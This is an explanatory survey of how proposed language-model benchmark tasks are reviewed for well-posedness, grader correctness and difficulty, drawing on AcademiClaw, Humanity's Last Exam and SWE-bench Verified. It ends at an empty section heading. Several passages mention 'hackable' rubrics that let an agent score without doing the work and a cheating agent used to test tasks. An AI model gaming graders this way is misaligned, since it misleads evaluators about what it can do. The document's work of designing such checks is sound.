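# Rating the quality of proposed benchmark tasks: well-posedness, usefulness and triviality in language-model evaluation

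## What a benchmark task consists of and how proposals are reviewed

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to measure and compare language models. Volunteers, students, academics and working engineers from outside the team that runs the benchmark propose many of the tasks, and reviewers then decide which proposals are good enough to keep. These decisions directly affect the results, because a model's score is usually a plain average over tasks, so a bad task counts as much as a good one. A model can lose points for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong, or gain points without understanding the problem if the question gives away its answer.

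### The parts of a task

Nearly every task has four parts. The instructions state what the model has to produce. The inputs are the material supplied with the instructions, such as a passage of text or a folder of data. The reference answer is the solution that the organisers treat as correct. The grader determines whether a response is correct. It can be an answer key, a test program, a rubric (a list of requirements with points attached) or a second language model. A task may contain one question or thousands, and a single question with its own score is called an item.

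*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 2,500 questions by academics and other specialists. One short sample question is about a small paired bone that hummingbirds have in the tendon sheet of a tail muscle. The task is to state, as a number, how many paired tendons this bone supports, with no inputs beyond the question. The contributor, who proposed the question, had to supply the reference answer, a detailed rationale, the academic subject, and a name and affiliation. Grading is nearly mechanical. A small model compares the final answer with the reference answer and allows for differences in format, so that a fraction can match a decimal.

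Tasks for agents are bulkier. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, a file editor and a web browser, which works through many steps on its own. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AcademiClaw*, describe a benchmark of 80 such tasks, one of which is to build a black-hole simulation that runs in a web browser and has a few simple controls. The task is a folder. One file holds the instructions, an optional subfolder holds reference material, another file lists the expected deliverables, and a program computes the score. The agent never sees that program. It has 100 points to give:

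- 10 for the presence and format of the required files
- 15 for the use of certain graphics components in the code, such as a perspective camera
- 25 for a language model's opinion on whether the code produces plausible physics, such as the bending of light
- 25 for a script that opens the page, rotates and zooms the view and tries the controls
- 25 for a vision model's comparison of screenshots with reference pictures

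A response passes at 75. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71, and more than half of the points it missed were for the screenshots.

The hummingbird item is easy to grade because it has one right answer. The black-hole task doesn't, so its quality depends almost entirely on whether its five separate checks reward what the instructions ask for. Other projects divide the parts slightly differently. Terminal-Bench's *Contributing*, the guide for people who write tasks for a benchmark of agents at the command line, counts a task as complete when it has a description, an environment, a solution and unit tests (small programs that check the result). The environment corresponds to the inputs but is a whole computer system, and the solution serves as the reference answer. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants a written specification before anyone builds the task. The specification includes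 the prompt, an outline of the steps with the hard ones marked, an estimate of how long the work would take a human and how much it would cost, and the scoring rubric.

### Why projects ask outsiders

One reason to accept tasks from outsiders is that no single team has expertise in every subject. Humanity's Last Exam, whose sample questions include one on hummingbird tails and another on the syllables of Biblical Hebrew, drew on nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions in 50 countries. LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning, also takes tasks from outsiders and reviews them for legal correctness.

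The other reason is realism. In *Good Benchmarks*, an essay that draws on Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) recalls that most of the benchmark's first tasks were things a contributor had once had to do at work. Bercovich finds it "a little crazy" that major laboratories buy semi-artificial tasks while people solve real problems every day. For version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team therefore asked for tasks that somebody would pay a human to do.

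Contributors usually get something in return. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and it offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. Terminal-Bench gave two points for each accepted task and co-authorship at six points. Such rewards attract experts, but they also give contributors a reason to focus on passing review rather than on making a good task. Bercovich has seen an author start from a weak idea, adjust it after each round of feedback until it meets every criterion, and end up with "a bad artificial task".

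The best-known early project to work this way is BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), released in June 2022. Synced's news article *444 Authors From 132 Institutions Release BIG-bench* (2022) reports that the 444 authors assembled 204 tasks on GitHub and planned to keep accepting more after peer review. Each task was either a file that paired inputs with target outputs or a Python program that queried the model and computed a score. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*, another account of the release, names three of the ten selection criteria: a task had to make sense to humans, be beyond what current models could solve, and require more than memorising the internet. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report that models have since reached accuracies above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, a subset of 23 tasks that researchers had picked for their difficulty.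 They also found shortcuts in the subset. For example, in a task on recognising shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle.

### One review from start to finish

AcademiClaw, released in May 2026, is a useful example because Lu and colleagues published how many proposals they rejected for each reason. The contributors were unpaid volunteers from an undergraduate course on large language models, who proposed problems from their own coursework, research, competitions and personal projects. Each had to confirm that at least one mainstream agent had already failed at the problem or had needed long back-and-forth to produce something acceptable. They submitted 230 proposals in a fixed folder layout, which software checked.

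Experts then reviewed the proposals in two rounds against five criteria:

- prompt clarity and completeness: the description is unambiguous and self-contained
- rubric correctness: the scoring logic reflects what the task is supposed to reward
- scoring reproducibility: the same submission gets consistent scores on repeated runs
- difficulty calibration: the task is neither trivially solvable nor impossibly underspecified
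- domain coverage balance: no field takes up too much of the benchmark

Two experts in the relevant area independently reviewed each surviving candidate and settled disagreements by discussion. If a reviewer found that a rubric gave inconsistent scores, the contributor could revise it and resubmit. Finally, the team ran an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on every accepted task to check whether the whole pipeline worked and the scores were stable.

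| Outcome | Proposals | Share of 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected: rubric defects (non-reproducible, hackable or too coarse) | 57 | 25% |
| Rejected: ambiguous prompt or missing description of the deliverable | 34 | 15% |
| Rejected: trivial or ill-posed | 28 | 12% |
| Rejected: field over-represented | 18 | 8% |
| Rejected: infeasible environment (dependencies that nobody could reproduce) | 13 | 6% |
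| Accepted | 80 | 35% |

The largest group of rejected proposals failed on grading. "Hackable" here means that an agent could score points without doing the work. These students had real problems and knew how to put them to an agent, but many could not write a program that distinguishes a good solution from a bad one. This fits Bercovich's experience that the grader is the hard part of a task. Faulty rubrics and ambiguous prompts together account for 91 of the 150 rejections.

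The 18 proposals from crowded fields may have been good, so only 132 were rejected for a defect. The row for trivial or ill-posed proposals combines two opposite faults, and it is impossible to tell how many of the 28 were too easy and how many had no proper answer. A student had reported that an agent struggled with each of these 28, so those reports were evidently not very reliable. Because the rows add up to exactly 150, each rejected proposal must be listed under only one reason, even if it had both a vague prompt and a broken rubric. The table therefore probably understates how common each fault was.

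Doubts about a task can remain after it is accepted. On one accepted task, which is to debug a web application, all six models that Lu and colleagues tested scored exactly 25. They take near-identical failures like this as evidence of systematic gaps in ability, and they may be right. But Bercovich treats it as a warning sign when several agents converge on the same wrong answer, since an obstacle in the task itself would have that effect, and identical scores deserve similar suspicion. The results look even odder on another task, merging machine-learning models, where all six scored exactly 70, five points short of a pass. The scores alone cannot show whether six quite different models lack the same skill to the same degree or whether something about the rubric puts 30 of the points out of reach.

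Other recent projects review proposals at least as heavily. *SkillsBench* (2026), which tests whether packaged know-how helps agents, kept 87 of 400 submissions from 142 contributors, or 22%. Before human review, software checked that the contributor's own solution passed completely and screened the instructions for signs that an AI had written them. *ASI-Bench* (2026) put its 60 research tasks, written by 21 scientists, through five rounds of human review, with more than 1,100 review assignments in all, or about 18 per task. For version 3.0, Terminal-Bench ran three agents on each task (a strong model, one that applies the known solution and one that tries to cheat), while domain experts looked for gaps between the instructions and the tests.

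Rejection rates are a poor measure of how strict these reviews were relative to each other. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of coding tasks, reports that reviewers rejected only about 25% of the tasks they reviewed, against 65% at AcademiClaw. But Terminal-Bench-LILT's automated checks had already removed the worst proposals, and its reviewers repaired tasks when this took reasonable effort. Most rejections in Humanity's Last Exam also came before human review, because a question was accepted for review only if current models failed it. This rule reduced over 70,000 attempts to about 13,000 questions, which reviewers scored on numerical scales.

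### What the lists of criteria have in common

Phan and colleagues wanted questions to be "precise, unambiguous, solvable, and non-searchable". The last criterion rules out questions that a quick web search would answer. Bercovich has seven criteria. A task should be verifiable (a program can reliably separate correct solutions from incorrect ones), well-specified (the description covers everything a correct outcome needs), solvable within its time and resource limits, difficult for a good reason, and realistic and valuable. It should also be outcome-verified (the grader checks the result and ignores how it was reached) and robust (the task behaves the same next year and on another machine).

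AcademiClaw's five criteria bring the total to sixteen. Many of them overlap, and almost all are versions of four questions.

| Question | AcademiClaw | Humanity's Last Exam | *Good Benchmarks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a determinate answer? | Prompt clarity; difficulty calibration (the "ill-posed" half) | Precise, unambiguous, solvable | Well-specified, solvable |
| Do instructions and grader match? | Prompt completeness, rubric correctness, scoring reproducibility | Short, easily verifiable answers (a format rule) | Verifiable, well-specified, outcome-verified, robust |
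| Does success matter? | No criterion | No criterion | Realistic and valuable |
| Is it hard enough? | Difficulty calibration (the "trivial" half) | Non-searchable | Difficult |

The one remaining criterion, AcademiClaw's balance between fields, applies to the collection as a whole, not to single tasks. A few placements are arguable. Robustness is grouped with the grader because a task that breaks when a software library changes will fail a response that passed a month earlier. The 13 infeasible environments in AcademiClaw had the same problem.

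The row on whether success matters has the fewest entries. Lu and colleagues relied on the source of the tasks, reasoning that a problem from a student's actual coursework is a real problem. Phan and colleagues told their reviewers to look for "tough and interesting questions" and to accept some film trivia and riddles. Bercovich says that being interesting is not enough and that a professional has to recognise the task as their job. Much of this disagreement comes from the benchmarks' different purposes. Humanity's Last Exam measures academic knowledge on closed questions, while Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can do somebody's work.

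Grading is also a point of disagreement. The black-hole rubric gives 15 points for particular components in the code. Bercovich would object that this checks the method, and it is fair only to the extent that the instructions ask for those components.

A task can fail any one of the four questions and pass the others:

- *No determinate answer.* Bercovich's example of a task to reject is "make this game more fun". The grader could be a judge model with those very words as its rubric, so that instructions and grader match perfectly, and still nothing would settle which responses are correct.
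- *Grader out of step.* A data-analysis task may have one correct result while the test program also checks for a particular software library that the instructions never mention. An agent that computes the right numbers by other means fails.
- *Doubtful value.* The hummingbird item has a definite answer, a simple grader and plenty of difficulty, and one may still wonder who needs a model to know it.
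- *Too easy.* AcademiClaw contains a task on graph algorithms from a student's real work, which survived both rounds of review, and all six models scored between 85 and 97 on it.

In practice, one fault can hide another. An agent that has to guess what the grader checks will often guess wrong, and its failure looks the same as failure on a hard task. Bercovich calls it a huge issue that so many proposals are "trivial once well specified", and describes authors who start with a working prompt and delete words until the agent fails. Such a task seems hard enough only because its instructions and grader do not match, so a reviewer who fixes the wording has to check the difficulty again.

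## Well-posedness: whether the question determines its answer

A grader can judge a response correctly only if the question has a correct answer. A question is well-posed if its stated assumptions and those standard in its field determine which answers are correct. To apply this strictly, a reviewer would list every reasonable reading of the question and the set of correct answers under each, counting equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5 as one answer. The question is well-posed if every reading gives the same non-empty set, even if the wording is ambiguous.

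The term "well-posed" comes from mathematics. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, has only one, and the solution changes continuously with the data, so a tiny change in the data can't produce a completely different solution. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar is well-posed, but working out yesterday's temperatures from today's is not, because tiny measurement errors lead to enormous errors in the result.

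The requirement that a solution exist also applies to benchmark questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found a chemistry question that failed it. The question used the wrong molecular masses, so its equation relating three protein units and their lipids had no solution. With corrected constants, each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which fits a known molecule, cardiolipin.

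Uniqueness can be relaxed to allow several right answers, as long as the set of right answers is definite and the grader knows it. A question that asks for a prime between 10 and 20 determines the set 11, 13, 17 and 19, and any one of them is correct. Other questions ask for the whole set. For *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,604 multiple-choice questions, each with at least two correct options. They scored responses by exact match and by the Jaccard index, which is the number of options in both the response and the key, divided by the number in either. If the key is A, B and C and a model picks A and B, exact match gives 0 and the Jaccard index gives 2/3. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score, 42%, and scored 74% on the Jaccard index.

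The stability condition doesn't carry over to benchmark questions. Asking whether 97 is prime and asking whether 98 is prime are both well-posed, even though changing the number by one changes the answer. A benchmark question does need an answer that stays the same under any reasonable reading, but the definition already requires that.

### Difficulty, wrong keys and loose wording

A well-posed question can be arbitrarily hard. Fermat's Last Theorem was well-posed for more than 350 years before anyone proved it.

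A well-posed question can also have a wrong answer key. One item in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what fraction of words the target accepts if the same model is used for both. The key was "less than 1", on the grounds that the hardware computes the two passes slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, because the algorithm accepts a word with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft) and the two probabilities are equal here.

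They classify this as a wrong answer, which it is in theory, but the contributor was right about real hardware. If the wording didn't specify whether it meant the algorithm or the machine, the question itself was faulty, and changing the answer key alone would not fix it. A bad key can be hard to tell from a bad question, so a reviewer who finds a surprising key should ask under which reading it would be true.

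Loose wording is harmless when context settles the meaning. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) lists a calculus question about a liver scan as well-formed. The question gives the liver's length, 15 cm, and eleven cross-sectional areas at intervals of 1.5 cm. The task is to estimate the volume with the Midpoint Rule, which multiplies the area in the middle of each slice by the slice's thickness. The question doesn't give the number of slices, but the measurements leave only one sensible choice, five slices of 3 cm, and the answer is 1,110 cubic centimetres.

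### Hard cases

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples of ill-formed questions. One is to compute the covariance of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 5). The products of the deviations from the means add up to 5. The sample covariance divides this by 3 to get 1.67, while the population covariance divides it by 4 to get 1.25. The question is therefore ambiguous in a general benchmark, but it would be well-posed in a set of exercises that fixes the convention at the start. Adding the word "sample" to the question would also remove the ambiguity.

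The other example is the question of how far a car travels when it accelerates uniformly from rest. The distance is ½at², but the question gives neither the acceleration a nor the time t. Accepting more than one answer wouldn't help, because every positive distance is correct for some a and t. The question would be well-posed if it asked for the formula.

Some questions have false premises, such as one that asks for the year of Einstein's second Nobel Prize. Einstein won only one, so if the grader accepts only a year, no response can be correct. If the grader accepts "there was no second prize", the question has a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing information or outdated facts, and questions to which nobody knows the answer. The correct response is to decline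 to give a definite answer. Training models to reason made them worse at this, by 24% on average. Even the question about the car could be a good item in such a benchmark. A reviewer therefore has to know what the grader counts as an answer before judging whether a question is well-posed.

Answers that change with date or place are probably the most common problem. The title of *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) is an example, since the answer depends on the year and on which championship the speaker means. The paper's language-model classifier labelled about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a well-known trivia set, and over 50% of those in another benchmark, FRAMES, as underspecified in this way. When a model rewrote the questions to be fully specified and kept the reference answers, accuracy consistently rose. The paper rightly treats this gain as an upper bound on the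 effect of underspecification, because the added details may also make an answer easier to find.

Benchmarks that ask about pictures have the same problem. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 59% of the questions in the E-VQA benchmark and 47% of those in InfoSeek are ambiguous. "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or diameter. "In which country or region does this animal live?" could be answered with "North America" or "United States", and a model loses the point if its answer is at a different level from the expected one. The paper attributes most of these ambiguities to automatic question writing, which leaves out the qualifiers.

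These rates seem less shocking given how people talk. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a finding from AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset, that over 50% of natural queries are ambiguous. In conversation, the listener assumes today's date and the speaker's country, or asks. A benchmark item's answer key is fixed when it is written, but a model may be tested on it years later with no one to ask. Including a date in the question would solve much of this problem.

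### The recheck of Humanity's Last Exam

The most thorough attempt to apply a definition of this kind to a finished benchmark is HLE-Verified, published in February 2026 by a team at Alibaba. Zhai and colleagues split each item into the problem, the final answer and the rationale (the contributor's written solution). They call a problem valid if it is self-consistent and "sufficiently specified for a unique or properly qualified solution", with every assumption either explicit or standard in the field. Their catalogue has 19 types of defect:

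- five in the problem: ambiguous or contradictory wording, a false factual premise, missing information, conflict with accepted theory, and notation errors that change the meaning
- four in the answer: incorrect, incomplete, too vague to verify, or garbled by notation errors
- ten in the rationale, such as circular reasoning, steps that contradict each other, and rules applied outside their scope

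Only the five problem defects bear directly on well-posedness.

In the first of two stages, outside experts judged each component valid or invalid. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the key. Systematic failure by strong models could prompt experts to look again, but agreement among models didn't count as proof that a key was right. Internal experts then weighed the evidence and passed an item only if they found no fault in the problem or the answer and no serious ambiguity. They passed 668 items (27%) without changes.

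In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for items that looked fixable. They were not to change what an item was meant to test. Models generated further proposals, and internal experts chose one proposal or combined several into a final version. This stage was confined to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct, and it produced 1,143 revised items (46%). The other 689 (28%) remain in the dataset as "uncertain", in effect the middle class of a three-class scale. Each has a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who could resolve it.

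Where experts could judge validity, wrong answer keys were a bigger problem in Humanity's Last Exam than ill-posed questions. Among the items that didn't pass the first stage, most problem statements were valid, but only about half of the answers were. Some revisions changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. It would therefore be wrong to call three quarters of the benchmark ill-posed. In the five revised subjects, most of the answer defects that experts found were simply incorrect answers (71% to 97%, depending on the subject). The validity of problem statements also varied by subject. Among items that didn't pass the first stage, over 92% had valid problem statements in mathematics and biomedicine, compared with only 22% to 30% in physics, engineering and the humanities, where most of the rest were uncertain, not invalid.

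The team then tested models on the text-only items before and after the changes. The revised items in this table are only those whose problem or answer changed.

| Model | All items, original | All items, HLE-Verified | Revised items, original | Revised items, HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
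| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 percentage points overall (DeepSeek's is slightly larger) and 30 to 40 points on the revised items. For most models the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on revised items, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the text-only items had a change that could affect the score. This is probably the best single estimate of how much of the benchmark had faults that mattered, though it excludes any faults in the uncertain items.

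The seven models rank in the same order on the faulty and corrected versions. The errors lowered every model's score and exaggerated some of the gaps between them.

Surprisingly, every model scores higher on the repaired items than on the corrected benchmark as a whole. This is probably because Humanity's Last Exam only accepted questions that models had failed, so an easy question could get in if its answer key was wrong. The repairs may also favour answers that models tend to give, since model answers were used to help choose which items to re-examine and supplied some of the proposed corrections. Experts made the final decisions, so this bias is unlikely to explain gains of 30 points or more, but it may have contributed.

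The models' stated confidence was a weak sign that a question was faulty. After experts repaired a faulty problem statement, the models' average confidence on that item rose by 2 to 11 points out of 100. At the low end, the difference is too small to be of much use to a reviewer.

### Asking models to flag ill-posed questions

Expert rechecks are slow and expensive, so an alternative is to ask models whether a question is well-posed. Zhang and colleagues did this in July 2026 as a side experiment in a paper about how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's answers. They used 1,690 questions from four benchmarks: 500 each from Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified, and 190 from GPQA-Diamond. GPT-5.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each judged whether each question was ill-formed. A question counted as ill-formed if it had several reasonable interpretations with different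 answers, or if it omitted something a reader needs to reach a single answer. Minor flaws in wording didn't count.

| Models that flagged the question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| One | 25.2% |
| Two | 11.6% |
| All three | 5.3% |

Depending on the threshold, between 5% and 42% of the questions in these widely used benchmarks are suspect. Each model flagged about 21% of the questions on average. If they had done so independently, all three would have flagged the same question at most about 1% of the time, rather than 5%. Still, a flagged question was most often flagged by only one model.

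Nobody checked the flags against expert judgement. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary annotators couldn't have done it, because most of the questions require specialist knowledge. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum so that the models would concentrate on the surface of the question. This probably helps with visible omissions, such as a missing acceleration, but a model that answers without thinking may also flag a question any chemist would understand, because it misses a convention that specialists take for granted. The number of flags had practically no correlation with how much irrelevant text changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on a question (between −0.01 and 0.02 in the basic analysis). Either ambiguity has little to do with that kind of instability or the flags measure ambiguity badly, and we can't tell which from this experiment. A human reviewer could sensibly start with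 the 5% of questions that got three flags, but the flags are no basis for rejecting a proposal.

### When competent people disagree

Some questions omit nothing and still divide competent readers. The best-studied examples come from natural language inference, a standard test of language understanding. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and annotators label whether the premise implies the hypothesis ("entailment"), rules it out ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"). *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses a premise about a place, possibly a stadium, that isn't large enough although about forty thousand people once squeezed in. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people". English has no threshold for "many", and three of five annotators chose entailment while two chose contradiction.

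Such an item is ill-posed by the definition above if its key holds a single label. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects to treating it as defective. A single correct label makes sense for "What is the capital of Italy?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?", where several views can be reasonable at once. Plank prefers the term "human label variation" to "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all hold, and reserves "error" for things like slips of attention. On this view, benchmark builders who delete contested items waste data and remove a real feature of language. Xu and colleagues, for example, whose benchmark includes questions on toxicity, excluded every question on which their three annotators did not reach consensus.

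We need data to tell how much of the disagreement is legitimate. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from two inference datasets, choosing items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from the other. Because they chose contested items, the changed labels make up only about 4% and 5% of the respective full sets.

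Two of their items show why five labels are too few. In both, the original annotators had split three to two in favour of entailment. In one, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Of the 100 new annotators, 93 chose neutral, so the old key was wrong. In the other, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The new annotators split 50 to 50.

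Some of the apparent variation, however, is error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four annotators label 500 contested items and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. In 38% of the items, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had originally given it. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50 when only labels still supported by at least one annotator who had given them were kept, and to 1.28 when only labels accepted by the other annotators were kept. Reconsideration therefore removes much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

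Annotators can disagree even about whether a label is an error. In one example, the premise was that a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later withdrew the label, but two colleagues found the reasoning for it acceptable.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical test for whether a task has one shared truth or several. They applied it to the second round of the same data, splitting the variation in approval by source. If there is one truth and some items are just confusing, approval should vary mostly between items. If there are several coherent readings, it should vary mostly between people, and certain pairs should regularly accept each other's reasons. The variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges,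 0.02 for label writers and 0.23 for particular pairings. The team concludes, partly from a second analysis of annotators' verdicts on their own labels, that the data fit several readings better than one truth.

That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence. A large difference between judges may only mean that some are stricter. The pairings are better evidence of shared readings, and their share is a quarter as large as the items' share. The test is a good idea, but it had only four annotators and needs more. Chew and colleagues also point out that two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut.

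More information about a question may not make people agree on its answer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 inference items whose premises were photo captions. The same five people judged each item twice, first with the caption and later with the photo. Disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85, and the average change was too small to distinguish from zero. People were also fairly confident when they disagreed. On captions that split them three to two, their average confidence was 4.7 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones. But the photo replaced the caption, so annotators may have lost some information as well as gained some. The result doesn't show that adding a missing date or unit to a question would fail to reduce disagreement.

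The usual reply to Plank's objection, which Plank also recommends, is to keep the contested items and change the grader. One option is to accept several answers. Jiang and de Marneffe trained a model to output every label that applies, and found this more informative than adding a fourth label for "complicated". *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) describes a benchmark of vague financial questions with a separately computed reference answer for each reading. Part of the score depends on which reading the response says it used. The covariance question could be graded the same way, with 1.67 correct for a response that names the sample convention and 1.25 for one that names the population convention.

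Another option is to score the model's probabilities against the spread of human labels. A simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Human labels for the parachute item split evenly between entailment and neutral, so a model that puts 100% on entailment has a distance of 0.5 from them, and a model that puts 55% on entailment and 45% on neutral has a distance of 0.05. With entailment as the key, plain accuracy would give both models full marks. In effect, the question becomes how many people would say that the hypothesis follows, which has a definite answer. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) adds the precaution of reporting results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't.

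This reply works, but it is expensive. Nie and colleagues paid up to $0.50 for ten labels, so 100 labels cost up to $5 per item, even for judgements any careful reader can make. For expert questions, nobody will find 100 qualified people per item. The answer also depends on who is asked, so the designers of such a benchmark have to state whose opinions it measures.

A distribution of labels can also hide a repairable fault. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out that modelling disagreement doesn't explain why readings diverge. Jiang and de Marneffe sorted the causes into ten types, five in the meaning of the sentences, three in the annotation guidelines and two in the habits of annotators. The vague "many" belongs to the first group, where the right remedy is a grader that allows for disagreement. The guideline group includes items whose truth depends on a time that the guidelines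 don't specify. Both kinds can produce the same split in the labels, but a project that preserves the second kind is measuring an omission in its own guidelines. A reviewer should find out why annotators disagreed before deciding whether to change the grader or the question.

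## Clear specification: whether the instructions match the grading

A task with a sensible goal and a definite answer can still be unfair if the grader checks for something other than what the instructions ask for. This happens most often with agent tasks, where a hidden test program decides the score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding task as valid if the set of responses that satisfy the instructions (I) is the same as the set that the grader accepts (G).

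When the instructions and the grading don't match, a response can meet every requirement in the instructions and still fail, or pass with part of the work missing. These errors offset each other, so a benchmark with many of both can still produce a plausible average score.

The tests can stay secret as long as the instructions state the requirements being tested. *Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, distinguishes hidden test instances from hidden requirements. If the instructions ask for a program that reads any valid JSON file, the grader can fairly use an unseen JSON file. If they ask for JSON and CSV but the grader also tests YAML, the task has a hidden requirement. Similarly, an instruction to write an error log doesn't justify requiring an exact sentence in it.

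### The two-grader test

Bercovich's rough guide is that if two experts each write a grader from the description of a well-specified task, anyone who passes one grader would also pass the other.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example of a task that fails this test. The task comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. A user of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, reported that one function ignores its "copy" setting because the value False is fixed in the code. The user pointed to the two relevant lines and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The agent gets this report and the library's code, and has to resolve the problem.

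One expert might decide that the setting should work and write a grader that checks whether True and False now have different effects. Another might decide that nobody needs the setting and write a grader that checks whether it has been removed. A response that makes the setting work passes the first grader and fails the second.

The real test matches neither expert's view. It checks for a deprecation warning (a notice that a feature is due to be removed) whenever someone uses the setting. The warning must match a fixed text that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". The library's maintainers chose this wording in a discussion that the agent can't see. An agent could correctly guess that they wanted a warning and still fail because it worded the warning differently.

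An item about sympy, a Python library for algebra, has no such problem. The bug report shows a function called kernS crashing on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the test checks that the function now returns that expression. Two experts would probably both write this check.

The two-grader test does not examine the benchmark's own grader, so two experts can agree perfectly about what the instructions mean while the test program checks something different. Dan and colleagues addressed this problem when they repaired faulty instructions. They gave each new version to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This check is good and takes fairly little work, but it covers only one reading of the instructions, and another competent engineer might still have failed.

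### SWE-bench Verified

Each item in SWE-bench (2023) comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The issue text serves as the instructions and the maintainers' fix as the reference answer. The grader consists of tests from the pull request (the package of changes) that contained the fix. Some of these tests fail before the fix and pass after it, while others check that nothing else has broken.

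These tests are poorly suited to grading because their writers had no reason to allow for more than one solution. They knew what the fix looked like and wanted to confirm that it worked.

In 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to find out how much this mattered. They had 93 Python developers check 1,699 randomly chosen items, with three developers rating each one. The developers had to pass an entry test built from 50 items that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully by hand. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to imagine an experienced engineer who has the whole codebase but can't ask for clarification. They then gave two ratings from 0 to 3:

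| Label | Issue text | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clear what a solution requires | Accept every possible solution |
| 1 | Some blanks, but a sensible interpretation exists | Accept most correct solutions, may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, with no clear picture of success | Miss some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else |

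OpenAI used the scikit-learn item as an example of a 2 for the issue text and a 3 for the tests. Labels of 2 and 3 counted as severe. OpenAI kept the highest of the three developers' labels, so one severe label was enough to remove an item.

OpenAI reported that 38.3% of the items had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. It removed 68.3% of the items in all, including some with other major faults. Because the first two percentages add up to 99.4%, at least 31% of all items must have had both faults. At least 23% had such tests even though no developer had found the issue text seriously vague, so reading the instructions alone would not have exposed those items.

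OpenAI said the filter probably removed too many tasks. It chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from those that remained. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the gain came from the new set having fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Models had therefore failed tasks on the original benchmark for reasons other than ability.

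The campaign paid much less attention to bad solutions that pass. It rated the tests on whether they would reject good solutions, and the only place to report a test that accepted bad ones was a general question about other major issues. The kernS test got a 0, the best label, with the comment that it covers all possible solutions. It does, but the lines added for the fix check only one input, so code that handled only that input would pass them too.

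### The audit of February 2026

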